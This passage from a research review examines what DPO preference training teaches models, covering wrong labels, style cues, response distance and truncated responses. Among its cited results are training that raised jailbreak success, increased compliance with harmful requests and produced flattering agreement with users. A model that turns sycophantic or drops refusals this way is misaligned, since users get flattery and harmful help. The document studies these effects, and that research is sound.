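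One comparison in their table shows that this can't explain all of the damage. The original human-labelled pairs and the pairs that set the dataset's chosen answer against the model's own have the same chosen responses, so these are equally far from the model's own writing. Yet replacing the rejected response with the model's own answer raised the average attack success rate from 26 to 57 per cent, so the damage must depend partly on what the model learns to avoid.

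That points to a simpler explanation, which is that many of the labels are wrong. The three recipes with high attack success rates are also the only three in which nobody checks that the model's own answer is worse. Some of those answers are presumably refusals, since the model has had safety training. By Kumar and colleagues' count, most of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe. If the pairs here are similar, the recipe that uses the dataset's chosen answers would often teach a model to prefer a harmful answer to its own refusal.

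GPT-4o's answers are much less likely to be harmful than the model's own, but when both refuse, DPO still makes the model's own refusal less likely. Wang and colleagues describe variants in which a reward model ranks the two answers, which would help test this, but their full table of safety results doesn't include those variants.

Training on pairs of refusals can make a model less safe even when the model wrote both responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports DPO training on pairs of a model's own responses to unsafe prompts, which were often two similar refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Suppressing one refusal also suppressed the other, and some of the lost probability went to compliance. To make a model safer, pairs of its own responses therefore also have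 to contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. Such pairs were probably more common in Wang and colleagues' experiment because they started from base models with only brief safety training.

### An experiment that would separate them

An experiment would have to vary a surface cue and distance independently to separate their effects. It could use four datasets with the same prompts. A judge would first have to confirm that every chosen response is safe and every rejected one is unsafe, to rule out wrong labels.

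| Who writes both responses | No added cue | Added cue |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Safe against unsafe | The same pairs, with a harmless closing sentence added to every chosen response |
| Another model | Safe against unsafe | The same pairs, with the same sentence added |

If surface cues cause the harm, both datasets with the added sentence should produce less safe models. If distance causes it, both datasets written by the other model should produce less safe models. Surface cues and distance could also both contribute.

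Learning to write a single sentence would be enough to produce the steep loss curve, even if the model learned nothing about safety. Suppose the model initially gives the sentence a log-probability of −40. With β at 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used, learning to write it with near certainty widens the implicit margin by about 4 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.018.

The strength of the cue can vary too. A formula in Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, gives the accuracy with which a single feature predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share p of chosen responses and q of rejected ones, independently of each other, the accuracy is

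1/2 + |p − q|/2

Adding the sentence to every chosen response and half the rejected ones would make it 75 per cent accurate as a cue for telling chosen from rejected responses, and adding it to all responses would make it useless as a cue.

Another test needs no new training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) create ties by changing only the surface features of a preferred response. The two versions are equally good, so a large implicit reward margin between them means that the model's implicit reward depends on surface features. Researchers could rewrite GPT-4o's refusals in the trained model's own style and measure the margin between each refusal and its rewrite. If these margins were almost as large as those on the original pairs, most of what the model had learned would be style.

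### Later evidence

Curci and colleagues come closest to repeating the experiment, though they tested abilities rather than safety. They took a DPO dataset with answers from many models, ranked by a language model, and replaced every chosen response with one from a larger model and every rejected response with one from a smaller model in the same family. Both responses therefore usually came from models other than the one being trained, which makes distance a less likely explanation for any difference.

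Training on the original dataset raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14. Yet across the experiments, models trained on fixed pairs ranked the training responses correctly about 27 percentage points more often. On answers to school mathematics problems, a classifier given only formatting features, excluding length, perfectly separated the responses of one pair of models.

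This supports the shortcut explanation, but the original dataset also used a judge. To test variety on its own, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without judging the pairs. This gave three of the four models they trained a better average than fixed pairs did, but the results stayed well below those for the judged dataset. Checking the labels may therefore matter more than hiding the source, which would fit the pattern in Wang and colleagues' table.

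*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) tested preference pairs made of a reference answer and the model's own answer to questions about a set of articles. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference mainly in style. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 56.2 to 52.8 per cent with the standard learning rate, and at best raised it to 56.5 per cent.

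The method swaps the chosen and rejected labels in pairs whose rejected answer is correct. If a share p of the pairs has a wrong rejected answer, each swapped pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p), which is about one half here. The two groups then have equal and opposite effects on style, which cancel at the start of training. With the same texts, accuracy rose to 59.2 per cent.

Dropping the pairs with a correct rejected answer left accuracy at about 56 per cent, so wrong labels were at most part of the problem. Style is a likely cause, although the reversed pairs also made the model's own correct answers more likely, which may have helped regardless of style.

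The distance between the training text and the model's own writing also seems to matter, at least for skills other than safety. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it learned from its own responses. When another model supplied the data, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often absent. But Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *ThinkSafe* that learning from an outside teacher can restore a reasoning model's safety, though sometimes at the expense of its reasoning. A model can evidently learn safety from another model's text when the training uses no rejected responses.

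Pairing answers from two different models can also teach more than style. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did so about 12 per cent of the time after SFT. The rate rose to 35 per cent after DPO on pairs with Qwen3-32B's answers as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, and fell to 0.6 per cent when the labels were swapped. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections far more often than Qwen3-0.6B, but the training pairs contained no clear examples of giving in.

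A classifier that identifies which model wrote a response may therefore be detecting traces of that model's behaviour as well as its formatting. If GPT-4o's readiness to refuse had transferred in the same way, Wang and colleagues' models should have become safer. Attacks on those models had high success rates, which suggests that something else outweighed this effect, or that the models already refused about as often as GPT-4o on the training prompts. Comparing how often GPT-4o and the models refused in those pairs would show which explanation is right.

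## Comparing the differences in the data with the differences learned

A rapidly falling loss shows that a model has learned to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, but not how it does so. To find out, Huang and Goyal compared the chosen responses in a dataset with the rejected ones, and then compared a model's answers before and after training. They also proposed a score, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), to predict which pairs teach mostly useful differences.

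### Three kinds of dataset

The main datasets use the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback with newly sampled responses. In a one-source dataset, a single model writes five responses to each prompt, and the ones that the reward model ArmoRM scores highest and lowest form the preference pair. In the ranked two-source dataset, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B write one response each, and the one ArmoRM scores higher is the chosen response. In the fixed two-source dataset, Gemma's response is always the chosen one because Gemma is the stronger model.

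Both two-source datasets contain the same texts. ArmoRM preferred Gemma's response in about 70 per cent of pairs, so always labelling Gemma's response as preferred reverses the other 30 per cent. This cuts the average reward margin from 0.0203 to 0.0102, because reversed pairs have negative margins. These figures imply that the margin before reversal averaged about 0.017 in the reversed pairs, compared with 0.022 in the rest, so the reversed pairs were not all near-ties.

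### The DCRM formula

With r for the reward margin, the score of a pair is

DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

Here σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The edit distance e is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the rejected response into the chosen one. The log-probability difference p is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. Huang and Goyal use the reward margin as a stand-in for the differences a model should learn, and e and p as stand-ins for all the differences between the responses. A high DCRM means useful differences make up a large part of the total.

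Two invented pairs of answers about how vaccines work both have a reward margin of 0.04, so the numerator, σ(0.04) − 0.5, is about 0.01 for each. In the first pair, the answers share most of their wording, but the rejected one gets a step wrong. They are 80 edits apart, and their log-probabilities differ by 19. In the second pair, the rejected answer makes the same mistake, but the answers also differ in length, layout and tone. They are 400 edits apart, and their log-probabilities differ by 99.

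- First pair: 0.01 / (80 + 19 + 1) = 0.0001
- Second pair: 0.01 / (400 + 99 + 1) = 0.00002

The first pair scores five times as high although ArmoRM sees the same gap in both.

A garbled rejected response would usually share few tokens with the chosen one and have a very low probability, so the pair would have a low DCRM even if its reward margin were wide. But many pairs that differ in values would also score low. A refusal of 30 tokens and a harmful answer of 400 tokens are at least 370 edits apart. Two well-written replies that take opposite sides on immigration may have equal rewards, which would make their DCRM 0.

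### Win rates after training

Huang and Goyal trained three small chat models with DPO and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The DCRM values are dataset averages multiplied by 100,000. On that scale, the two invented pairs would score 10 and 2.

| Training pairs | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Reward margin | DCRM | Win rate |
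|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | – | – | 14.15 |
| Its own samples, ranked | 434 | 120 | 0.042 | 7.53 | 22.80 |
| Llama-3-8B samples, ranked | 427 | 61 | 0.020 | 3.81 | 27.81 |
| Gemma samples, ranked | 370 | 85 | 0.017 | 3.15 | 24.57 |
| Mistral samples, ranked | 526 | 176 | 0.021 | 1.68 | 19.43 |
| Gemma and Mistral, ranked | 542 | 228 | 0.020 | 1.17 | 20.01 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 542 | 228 | 0.010 | 0.44 | 10.31 or 17.79 |

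The last row has two win rates because the paper contradicts itself. Its main results give 10.31, but its appendix gives 17.79 for the same dataset and assigns 10.31 to one in which Gemma's response is always chosen over Llama-3-8B's. In both versions, 10.31 belongs to a dataset in which the chosen response always comes from a stronger model. The discrepancy affects how harmful this appears, because 10.31 is worse than no training and 17.79 is better.

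The other two models had slightly higher win rates with fixed labels than with no training, rising from 12.57 to 13.26 for Llama-2-7B and from 16.07 to 16.81 for Gemma-2B. However, all three models had lower win rates with fixed labels than with ArmoRM's labels on the same texts. Fixed labels also seem to have damaged other skills. Llama-2's accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 23.28 to 18.62 per cent with fixed labels, but only to 22.16 per cent with ArmoRM's.

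Distance can't explain the damage from fixed labels, because it is identical in the two datasets. One possible cause is that 30 per cent of the labels are wrong by ArmoRM's standard. Another is that fixed labels make surface features of Gemma's responses reliable cues to which response is chosen. Suppose 80 per cent of Gemma's responses contain an emoji and 10 per cent of Mistral's do. An emoji then predicts a fixed label with 85 per cent accuracy, by the formula from Curci and colleagues. If ArmoRM instead chooses Gemma's response 70 per cent of the time, without regard to emojis, emojis appear in 59 per cent of chosen responses and 31 per cent of rejected ones, and the accuracy drops to 64 per cent.

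### How well DCRM predicts improvement

Across the trained models, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in win rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward margin alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 with gains on Arena-Hard but only 0.20 with gains on MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations.

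A correlation of 0.59 means that DCRM accounts for about a third of the variation in improvement. The analysis used 13 kinds of dataset and three models, which gives at most 39 points, too few to establish that DCRM predicts better than either distance does. The table also contains a clear exception. Samples from Llama-3-8B had about half the DCRM of the model's own samples but produced a better model.

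Huang and Goyal tested this more directly by changing the pairs while keeping the same pool of responses. For each prompt, they used the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the pair with the widest reward margin. For Llama-3.2-1B's own samples, this narrowed the average margin from 0.042 to 0.036 and nearly halved the log-probability difference, and the win rate rose from 22.80 to 24.77. The win rate rose in all nine of their comparisons, which covered three models and three pools, by between 0.05 and 3.75 points. Many of these gains are too small to mean much individually, but nine out of nine is unlikely to be luck. Giving up a little reward margin for more similar responses seems to help.

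Similarity alone isn't enough, though. Llama-2 reached a win rate of only 14.81 when trained on the pairs with the most similar responses, regardless of reward margin, compared with 22.41 when trained on pairs chosen by the full formula.

### When distance is useful

Distance is a poor proxy for noise when the task has a clear right answer. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. They first trained each model to imitate GPT-4o's working programs, then used DPO on pairs of a working GPT-4o program and a program that had failed at least one test. They kept the chosen programs the same and varied only the source of the failing ones.

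Models of every size tested learned more from smaller models' failures than from their own. When Cai and colleagues replaced failures by the 14-billion-parameter model's original version with failures by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of correct programs rose from 59.73 to 63.28 per cent. They also sorted failures from a 1.5-billion-parameter model by how probable the reference model found them. Training with the less probable failures resulted in 63.14 per cent correct programs, compared with 61.88 per cent for the more probable ones.

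DCRM would probably rank these in the opposite order. The reference model had already learned to imitate GPT-4o, so the chosen programs were fairly likely, and pairing them with less likely failures would increase p. But tests had confirmed every label, which removes one risk of distant pairs in chat data, that a reward model may be scoring style.

Cai and colleagues also tried rejected responses that were useless as answers. Gibberish of the same length as the failing programs taught the models little more than further training on the chosen programs did. Failing programs from other prompts worked better than gibberish, even with their tokens shuffled. Gibberish rejections may therefore add little, at least in code, while an off-topic response can still carry some information about what programs look like.

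### Features in the pairs and in the outputs

To see which differences the numbers in DCRM reflect, Huang and Goyal drew 200 random pairs from each dataset and asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent features on which the responses differed. It chose from 11 "relevant" features taken from ArmoRM, such as correctness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and 21 "irrelevant" ones, such as tone, humour, empathy and writing style. Where it made sense, GPT-4o-mini also stated which response was better on that feature. They showed it each pair in both orders, without indicating which response was the chosen one.

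They then did the same with 200 pairs of answers to AlpacaEval prompts, each with one answer from the trained model and one from the model before training. They call a difference "desired" if the feature is relevant and the chosen response or the trained model's answer is better on it. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Dataset | Relevant, in the pairs | Desired, in the pairs | Relevant, in the outputs | Desired, in the outputs |
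|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own samples, ranked | 64.67 | 43.25 | 60.08 | 37.50 |
| Gemma and Mistral, ranked | 61.75 | 39.92 | 60.33 | 34.17 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 62.50 | 36.33 | 60.17 | 23.33 |

The order is the same in the pairs and in the outputs, which supports the idea that the more of something the data contains, the more of it models learn. In another check, on Llama-2 trained on its own samples, the features that differed most often in the pairs also tended to differ most often in the outputs. This was true of both relevant and irrelevant features.

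But the two gaps differ in size. Desired differences are 7 percentage points more common in the model's own ranked samples than in the fixed pairs, and 14 points more common in the resulting outputs. With 200 pairs per dataset, the margin of error for such a comparison could be as much as 10 points, so the 7-point gap in the data may be due to chance, while the 14-point gap in the outputs almost certainly isn't.

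About 60 per cent of the differences in the outputs are relevant whichever dataset the model trained on. This also complicates Huang and Goyal's explanation that fixed labels fail because models pick up irrelevant features instead of relevant ones. The model was better on 62 per cent of the relevant differences (37.50 out of 60.08) after training on its own samples, but on only 39 per cent after training on the fixed pairs, which means that the fixed pairs often made its answers less correct or less helpful.

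One weakness of this measure is that GPT-4o-mini names three features for every pair, however much the answers differ. A model that hardly changed could therefore have the same percentages as one that changed completely, and adding many emojis to every answer might barely affect them. GPT-4o-mini also judged the win rates, so its biases could influence both sets of results in the same way.

### Style that carries over

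Counting tokens reveals differences that three-feature summaries miss. Huang and Goyal calculated each token's share of the text in the chosen and rejected responses, and in Llama-2's answers before and after training on the fixed pairs. The tokens whose share grew most in the model's answers included the asterisks that mark bold text and bullet points, which were also much more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

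Emojis also carried over from the data. Gemma used more of them than Mistral, and Llama-2 began to add them to its answers, for instance when a user asked who Larry Page was. Huang and Goyal count five emoji tokens among the ten that gained most in the answers. However, the one they say was also common in the chosen responses is actually the code for a line break, so their token counts are better evidence that layout carried over than that emojis did.

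Training can produce broken text even when the chosen responses are sound. A second test paired human solutions to GSM8K problems with Llama-2's own solutions and always labeled the human ones as chosen. Accuracy fell from 23.88 to 18.20 per cent. The human solutions contained more digits, and the trained model also wrote more digits, in repetitive sentences full of senseless arithmetic. When asked about the cost of eating two yogurts a day for a month, the model reached $37.50 before training and multiplied numbers to reach an 18-digit result afterwards.

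Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tested how much preference training depends on style. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic or style. They kept Gemma-2 models frozen and trained a small add-on that could only turn these features up or down. They used UltraFeedback as the training data and the loss from SimPO, a method like DPO but without a reference model.

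In the 2-billion-parameter model, switching off the add-on's control of style features, such as punctuation and list formatting, raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off its control of features related to ethics, safety and honesty raised the loss only to 2.63. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much in this model and nearly 6 times as much in the 9-billion-parameter model.

This is good evidence that style is an easy way to lower the loss on UltraFeedback, but weaker evidence about what ordinary training teaches, because the add-on ruined the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.71 to 0.20 per cent. Ferrao and colleagues also used a language model to sort the features into categories, and it agreed moderately with human labels.

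### Predicting changes before training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made the same comparison as Huang and Goyal on a larger scale, using a sparse autoencoder instead of a list of 32 features. They grouped the autoencoder's features into clusters and measured how much more active each cluster was on chosen than on rejected responses in Dolci, an open preference dataset. Then they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and measured how each cluster's activity changed in the model's own answers.

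The differences in the data accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). When Bhalla and colleagues predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58 per cent. They took the prompts for the answers from Dolci, so both figures may be lower on unfamiliar prompts.

Some of the predicted changes involved values. Some clusters contained pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, and after DPO the model complied with harmful requests more often, as predicted. The prediction from other clusters was that the model would flatter users who proposed speculative ideas about physics, and it did. An average over a whole dataset could easily miss this second change, since such clusters often cover only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

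Curci and colleagues show mathematically how averages can hide a cue. Suppose headings appear in 60 per cent of chosen and 10 per cent of rejected answers about mathematics, and in the reverse proportions in answers about cooking. If the two topics are equally common, headings have no overall relation to the label. Within each topic, though, headings predict the label with 75 per cent accuracy, and a model can easily tell mathematics from cooking. A random sample of 200 pairs, analysed without separating the topics, would show nothing unusual.

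### Noise depends on the aim

Huang and Goyal define irrelevant features as those that the task doesn't target. Writing style fits that definition for a question about Larry Page, but they apply the same list to every prompt. For a letter of condolence, tone is a large part of what makes one response better than another. The distinction is unclear even for factual questions. Huang and Goyal count honesty as relevant and certainty as irrelevant, but a response that sounds certain about something its author doesn't know is arguably dishonest.

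Much of the "irrelevant" list, which includes friendliness, empathy, politeness, humour, sarcasm and whether a response is caring, describes what someone training a model's character wants to change. If a developer wanted a warmer model, a dataset that changed only the model's tone would be a success, but Huang and Goyal would count none of its differences as desired. They treat the transfer of one model's manner to another as contamination, but in this case it would be evidence that the method works.

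A pair's DCRM likewise depends on the aim, because the reward margin depends on what counts as "better". Suppose two replies to a user whose dog has died give the same advice, one warmly and one curtly. They are 80 edits apart and their log-probabilities differ by 19, as in the first vaccine pair. If ArmoRM gives them a margin of 0.002, the DCRM (again multiplied by 100,000) is 0.5. If a reward model trained to score warmth gives the same pair a margin of 0.04, the DCRM is 10.

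Replacing the reward model wouldn't fix DCRM's denominator, however. A change in character may affect nearly every sentence of a reply, so DCRM could penalize a pair for some of the edits a developer wants. A better measure would count only the differences that don't serve the developer's aim, such as a change of topic or a factual error in the warmer reply.

Bhalla and colleagues make the choice of aim explicit by adjusting the reward:

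r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here s measures how strongly a response expresses a trait. A positive λ discourages the model from learning the trait, and a negative λ encourages it to. This adjustment was used to reduce bold text, emojis and tables and, with its sign reversed, to make a model more playful. A language model judged the answers more playful as the adjustment grew stronger, but scores on general benchmarks fell roughly in proportion.

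## Training on shortened responses

Researchers can also test what models learn from preference pairs by deleting part of each response and training on the rest. If a model learns as much from the first half of every response as from the full responses, the second half contributed little. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes this test on several datasets. The researchers shortened both responses in each pair by the same percentage and kept the original label.

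One example is a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The chosen response begins "9.9 is greater than 9.11", and the rejected one begins with the reverse. Both go on to explain their answers, but a reader can pick the better response after the first sentence.

### Reward models trained on openings

Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2B as a reward model on full and shortened versions of UltraFeedback, a Skywork dataset and an RLHFlow dataset. They repeated the experiment on SHP, a dataset of human-written responses, to check that the effect doesn't come from the way language models write. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent.

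| Training data | Full length | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Cutting the responses to half their length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on three datasets and raised it by 6 points on RLHFlow. Nearly all of that gain came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.84 to 83.74 per cent. This is odd, since reasoning usually reaches its result at the end. Perhaps the model had learned a cue from the full responses that misleads it on those questions.

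The losses from deeper cuts, which Qi and colleagues describe as small, look larger when accuracy is compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would score. Models trained on the first quarter of each response kept 85 per cent of their lead over guessing on SHP, 77 per cent on Skywork, 57 per cent on UltraFeedback and only 35 per cent on RLHFlow. The RLHFlow figure may be too low, because it is based on the published total of 55.62, while the four category scores behind that total average 60.6. Some of the loss may come from training on fragments and testing on whole responses, which would lower accuracy even if the fragments contained all the relevant information.

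### DPO on the same cuts

For DPO, Qi and colleagues used only the Skywork data. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 21.45 on AlpacaEval 2. Training on full responses raised the win rate to 24.90. Training on the first 50, 40, 33 and 25 per cent of each response gave win rates of 25.19, 24.85, 23.51 and 21.13, respectively.

Training on half of each response worked as well as training on the whole response, but full-length training gained only 3.45 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Training on only the first quarter of each response produced no gain.

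### Where in a response the signal lies

The implicit reward offers a way to locate the signal, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With y_t for token number t and y_<t for the tokens before it, the implicit reward is

h(x, y) = β · Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π₀(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Qi and colleagues stopped this sum at different points in the responses and checked whether the chosen response already had the higher total. They used an existing DPO-trained Llama model, with its SFT version as the reference model. The partial sums agreed with the labels more often as they covered more of the response, but agreement was already fairly high after the opening.

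The second measurement compares the two models' next-token predictions. Qi and colleagues let the DPO model write responses and sampled 1,000 candidates for the next token at each position. The average of log(π/π₀) over these candidates estimates the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was highest for the first tokens and fell steeply after them.

The opening can have a higher divergence per token than the rest of the response and still account for less than half of the total change. If the divergence were 0.3 for each of the first 50 tokens and 0.05 for each of the next 450, the opening would contribute 15 to the total and the rest 22.5. Language models are also less certain at the start of a response, when many continuations are still possible, so training has more room to change their predictions there.

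Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured the effect of an opening more directly. They took 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, cut both responses after k tokens, had a language model complete each fragment several times, and scored the results with ArmoRM. Completions of the chosen openings scored higher than completions of the rejected ones, even when k was small. The difference grew with k, but more and more slowly. An early difference affects the quality of the rest of the response, even when another model writes it.

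Qi and colleagues derived two decoding methods, which are ways of picking tokens when a model writes:

- Length control takes the first t tokens from the DPO model and all later ones from the reference model.
- KL threshold control takes a token from the DPO model wherever the divergence exceeds a set value b, and from the reference model everywhere else.

Both methods were compared with a token-by-token blend of the reference model π₀ and the DPO model π, which gives each token a probability proportional to π₀ · (π/π₀)^a. Setting a to 0 gives the reference model, and 1 gives the DPO model. For the same total divergence from the reference model, both methods scored higher than the blend on the reward model FsfairX. The result for length control suggests that the reference model can continue well from a good opening. For example, a model that has written "9.9 is greater than 9.11" will probably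 then give the right explanation.

The published version of the study acknowledges another possible reason why the endings add so little. DPO may be poor at learning from later tokens, in which case the endings could contain useful information that it misses.

### Equal cuts and equal lengths

Cutting both responses in a pair to the same percentage of their length preserves a surface cue, their relative length. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, halving them leaves 200 and 100, and the chosen one is still twice as long. A model could do well on the shortened pairs by learning to prefer longer responses.

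Xiao, Chen and colleagues removed this cue with a method they call POET, which cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one. They also tried both kinds of cut at several percentages, training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| What remains of each response | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
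| A share of its own length | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| A share of the shorter response's length | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |

Making the lengths equal helped far more than shortening did. It raised the win rate from 12.9 to 24.7, even though the shorter half of the responses stayed whole. Xiao, Chen and colleagues' comparison with two other methods suggests that the gain came mostly from equalising length, although they credit the extra weight on early tokens. SamPO, which reduces length bias by calculating the implicit reward from a random selection of tokens, reached 22.4 without favouring early tokens. D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight, reached only 15.1.

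The opening of a response may still matter for reasons other than length. SimPO already corrects partly for length by averaging over tokens. With SimPO, POET raised the win rate from 20.0 to 24.2, whereas random selection didn't help (19.6). POET's benefits also depend on the model and the test. On Arena-Hard, an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model scored lower after DPO with POET (29.1) than after ordinary DPO (36.3).

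Shortening responses is safer when the reward margin is large. In three experiments with SimPO, the average margins were 0.006, 0.023 and 0.029. After POET shortened the responses, the better response still had the better opening in 93.8, 98.5 and 98.9 per cent of pairs, respectively. POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points in the first experiment and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points in the others. Three experiments are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a clearly worse response is more likely to go wrong early. Mathematics is an exception because two solutions may differ only in their last line. Xiao, Chen and colleagues warn against using POET for mathematics.

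### An opening can contain more than style

These experiments support the claim that the start of a response is often enough to predict its label. The start can contain the response's main point as well as its style, so these results don't show that the label depends on style. In the response about 9.9 and 9.11, the opening words contain the answer. In a reply about immigration, the first sentence can give the position and the rest can be arguments for it. A response that refuses a request usually does so at the start.

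Some of the results fit this reading. Qi and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of UltraFeedback's four ratings. Using only the first tenth of each response reduced accuracy from 87 to 76 per cent for honesty and from 85 to 64 per cent for truthfulness. Accuracy may have fallen less for honesty because a response can admit uncertainty early, whereas false claims can appear anywhere in it. But the ratings come from GPT-4, whose scores for different qualities tend to rise and fall together, so the honesty model may partly have learned general quality.

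Cutting the Skywork responses to their first quarter lowered the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions only slightly, from 82.16 to 80.30 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat questions from 80.73 to 59.78. One would expect this difference if a response's first words show whether the model refuses. On UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, however, safety accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points.

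POET also produced safer models than ordinary DPO. Xiao, Chen and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the safer response as the chosen one, then used a safety classifier to judge the models' answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench. The share of safe answers rose from 45.2 per cent with ordinary DPO to 82.1 per cent with POET for Mistral, and from 78.3 to 87.3 per cent for Llama. They attribute the gain to the first words of a response showing whether it refuses or complies. But if Kumar and colleagues are right that few pairs in this dataset contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, that explanation can't hold for most pairs. Removing the length cue may have contributed here too.

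Even when the opening of a response expresses a value, a model may learn only the opening. It could learn to begin with an apology and still give harmful help whenever a reply begins differently. One could test this by supplying the first few words of a compliant answer and seeing whether the model still declines. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened data may improve scores while moving models further from human values, but they did not measure the models' values, so this remains a conjecture.

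### When only the rejected response stops early

Qi and colleagues removed the ending from both responses, so having an ending couldn't distinguish chosen from rejected. The worry about high-contrast pairs applies when only the rejected response breaks off, because the missing ending is then a difference between the two.

The simplest version shows what DPO would learn. Suppose the chosen response consists of an opening u, a continuation v and an end marker, the special token with which a model ends its answer. The rejected response is u alone. The shared opening cancels, which leaves

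log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = log π(v, end | x, u)

DPO then makes the continuation and the end marker more likely after that opening, but gives no direct signal about the opening itself. If u argued for closing a border, the pair would teach the model to finish the argument without teaching it whether to make the argument. Training software may add an end marker where the rejected text breaks off, in which case the model also learns not to stop there.

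Most cut-off responses aren't shortened copies of the chosen response, so a model can learn several things at once from a real pair. If the chosen response is a complete refusal and the rejected one is half a recipe for a poison, they differ in both values and completeness. Length limits cut off any response that is too long, so they can also truncate the chosen one, and will do so more often than the rejected one where chosen responses tend to be longer.

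No published experiment seems to train on preference pairs in which only the rejected response is cut off. Some developers exclude such pairs. *Q-Reflector* (2026), for instance, requires both responses to be complete. The nearest case that uses pairs is DharmaOCR, a system that transcribes text from images. According to a post on the Hugging Face blog, its developers used DPO with correct transcriptions as chosen and the model's own endless repetitions as rejected. They wanted to stop the repetition, and pairs like these are well suited to stopping one particular failure.

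Reinforcement learning provides closer evidence on cut-off text. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first, the limit cut off about 40 per cent of the model's solutions, which earned a reward of 0 because they had no final answer. Overall accuracy rose in the first 100 training steps, mainly because the model finished more solutions, even though accuracy among the finished ones fell sharply.

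This fall suggests that the model was learning to finish instead of learning mathematics, but a change in which problems it finished may also explain it. At the start, the solutions that fit within the limit were probably to easier problems. As the model learned to write more briefly, more solutions to harder problems would have fit, lowering average accuracy without any loss of ability. After the first 100 steps, accuracy among finished solutions began to rise. By the end of this stage, the model's solutions averaged about 5,400 tokens, down from 12,500, and its accuracy with a 32,000-token limit was similar. Penalising cut-off text taught the model to finish, apparently without lasting harm to its accuracy. However, *DAPO* (2025) warns that such penalties can punish sound reasoning merely for being long.

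Ordinary DPO can disturb how a model ends its answers. In *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue about autism intervention, a model trained with SFT and then DPO was less likely to produce the end marker after a complete answer than one trained with SFT alone. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that including end markers in the DPO loss could lead to repetition or abrupt endings, so Meta left them out. Pairs with a cut-off rejected response might fix this problem or make it worse, for example by teaching a model to keep going when it should stop.

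An experiment could test how much models learn about values from cut-off rejections. One model would train on pairs of complete responses with opposite positions. A second would train on the same chosen responses, but the rejected response in each pair would be the first half of the chosen one. If the second model finished more of its answers but its positions moved much less than the first model's, it would be learning surface competence and little about values.

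## Whether the better answer or the difference does the teaching

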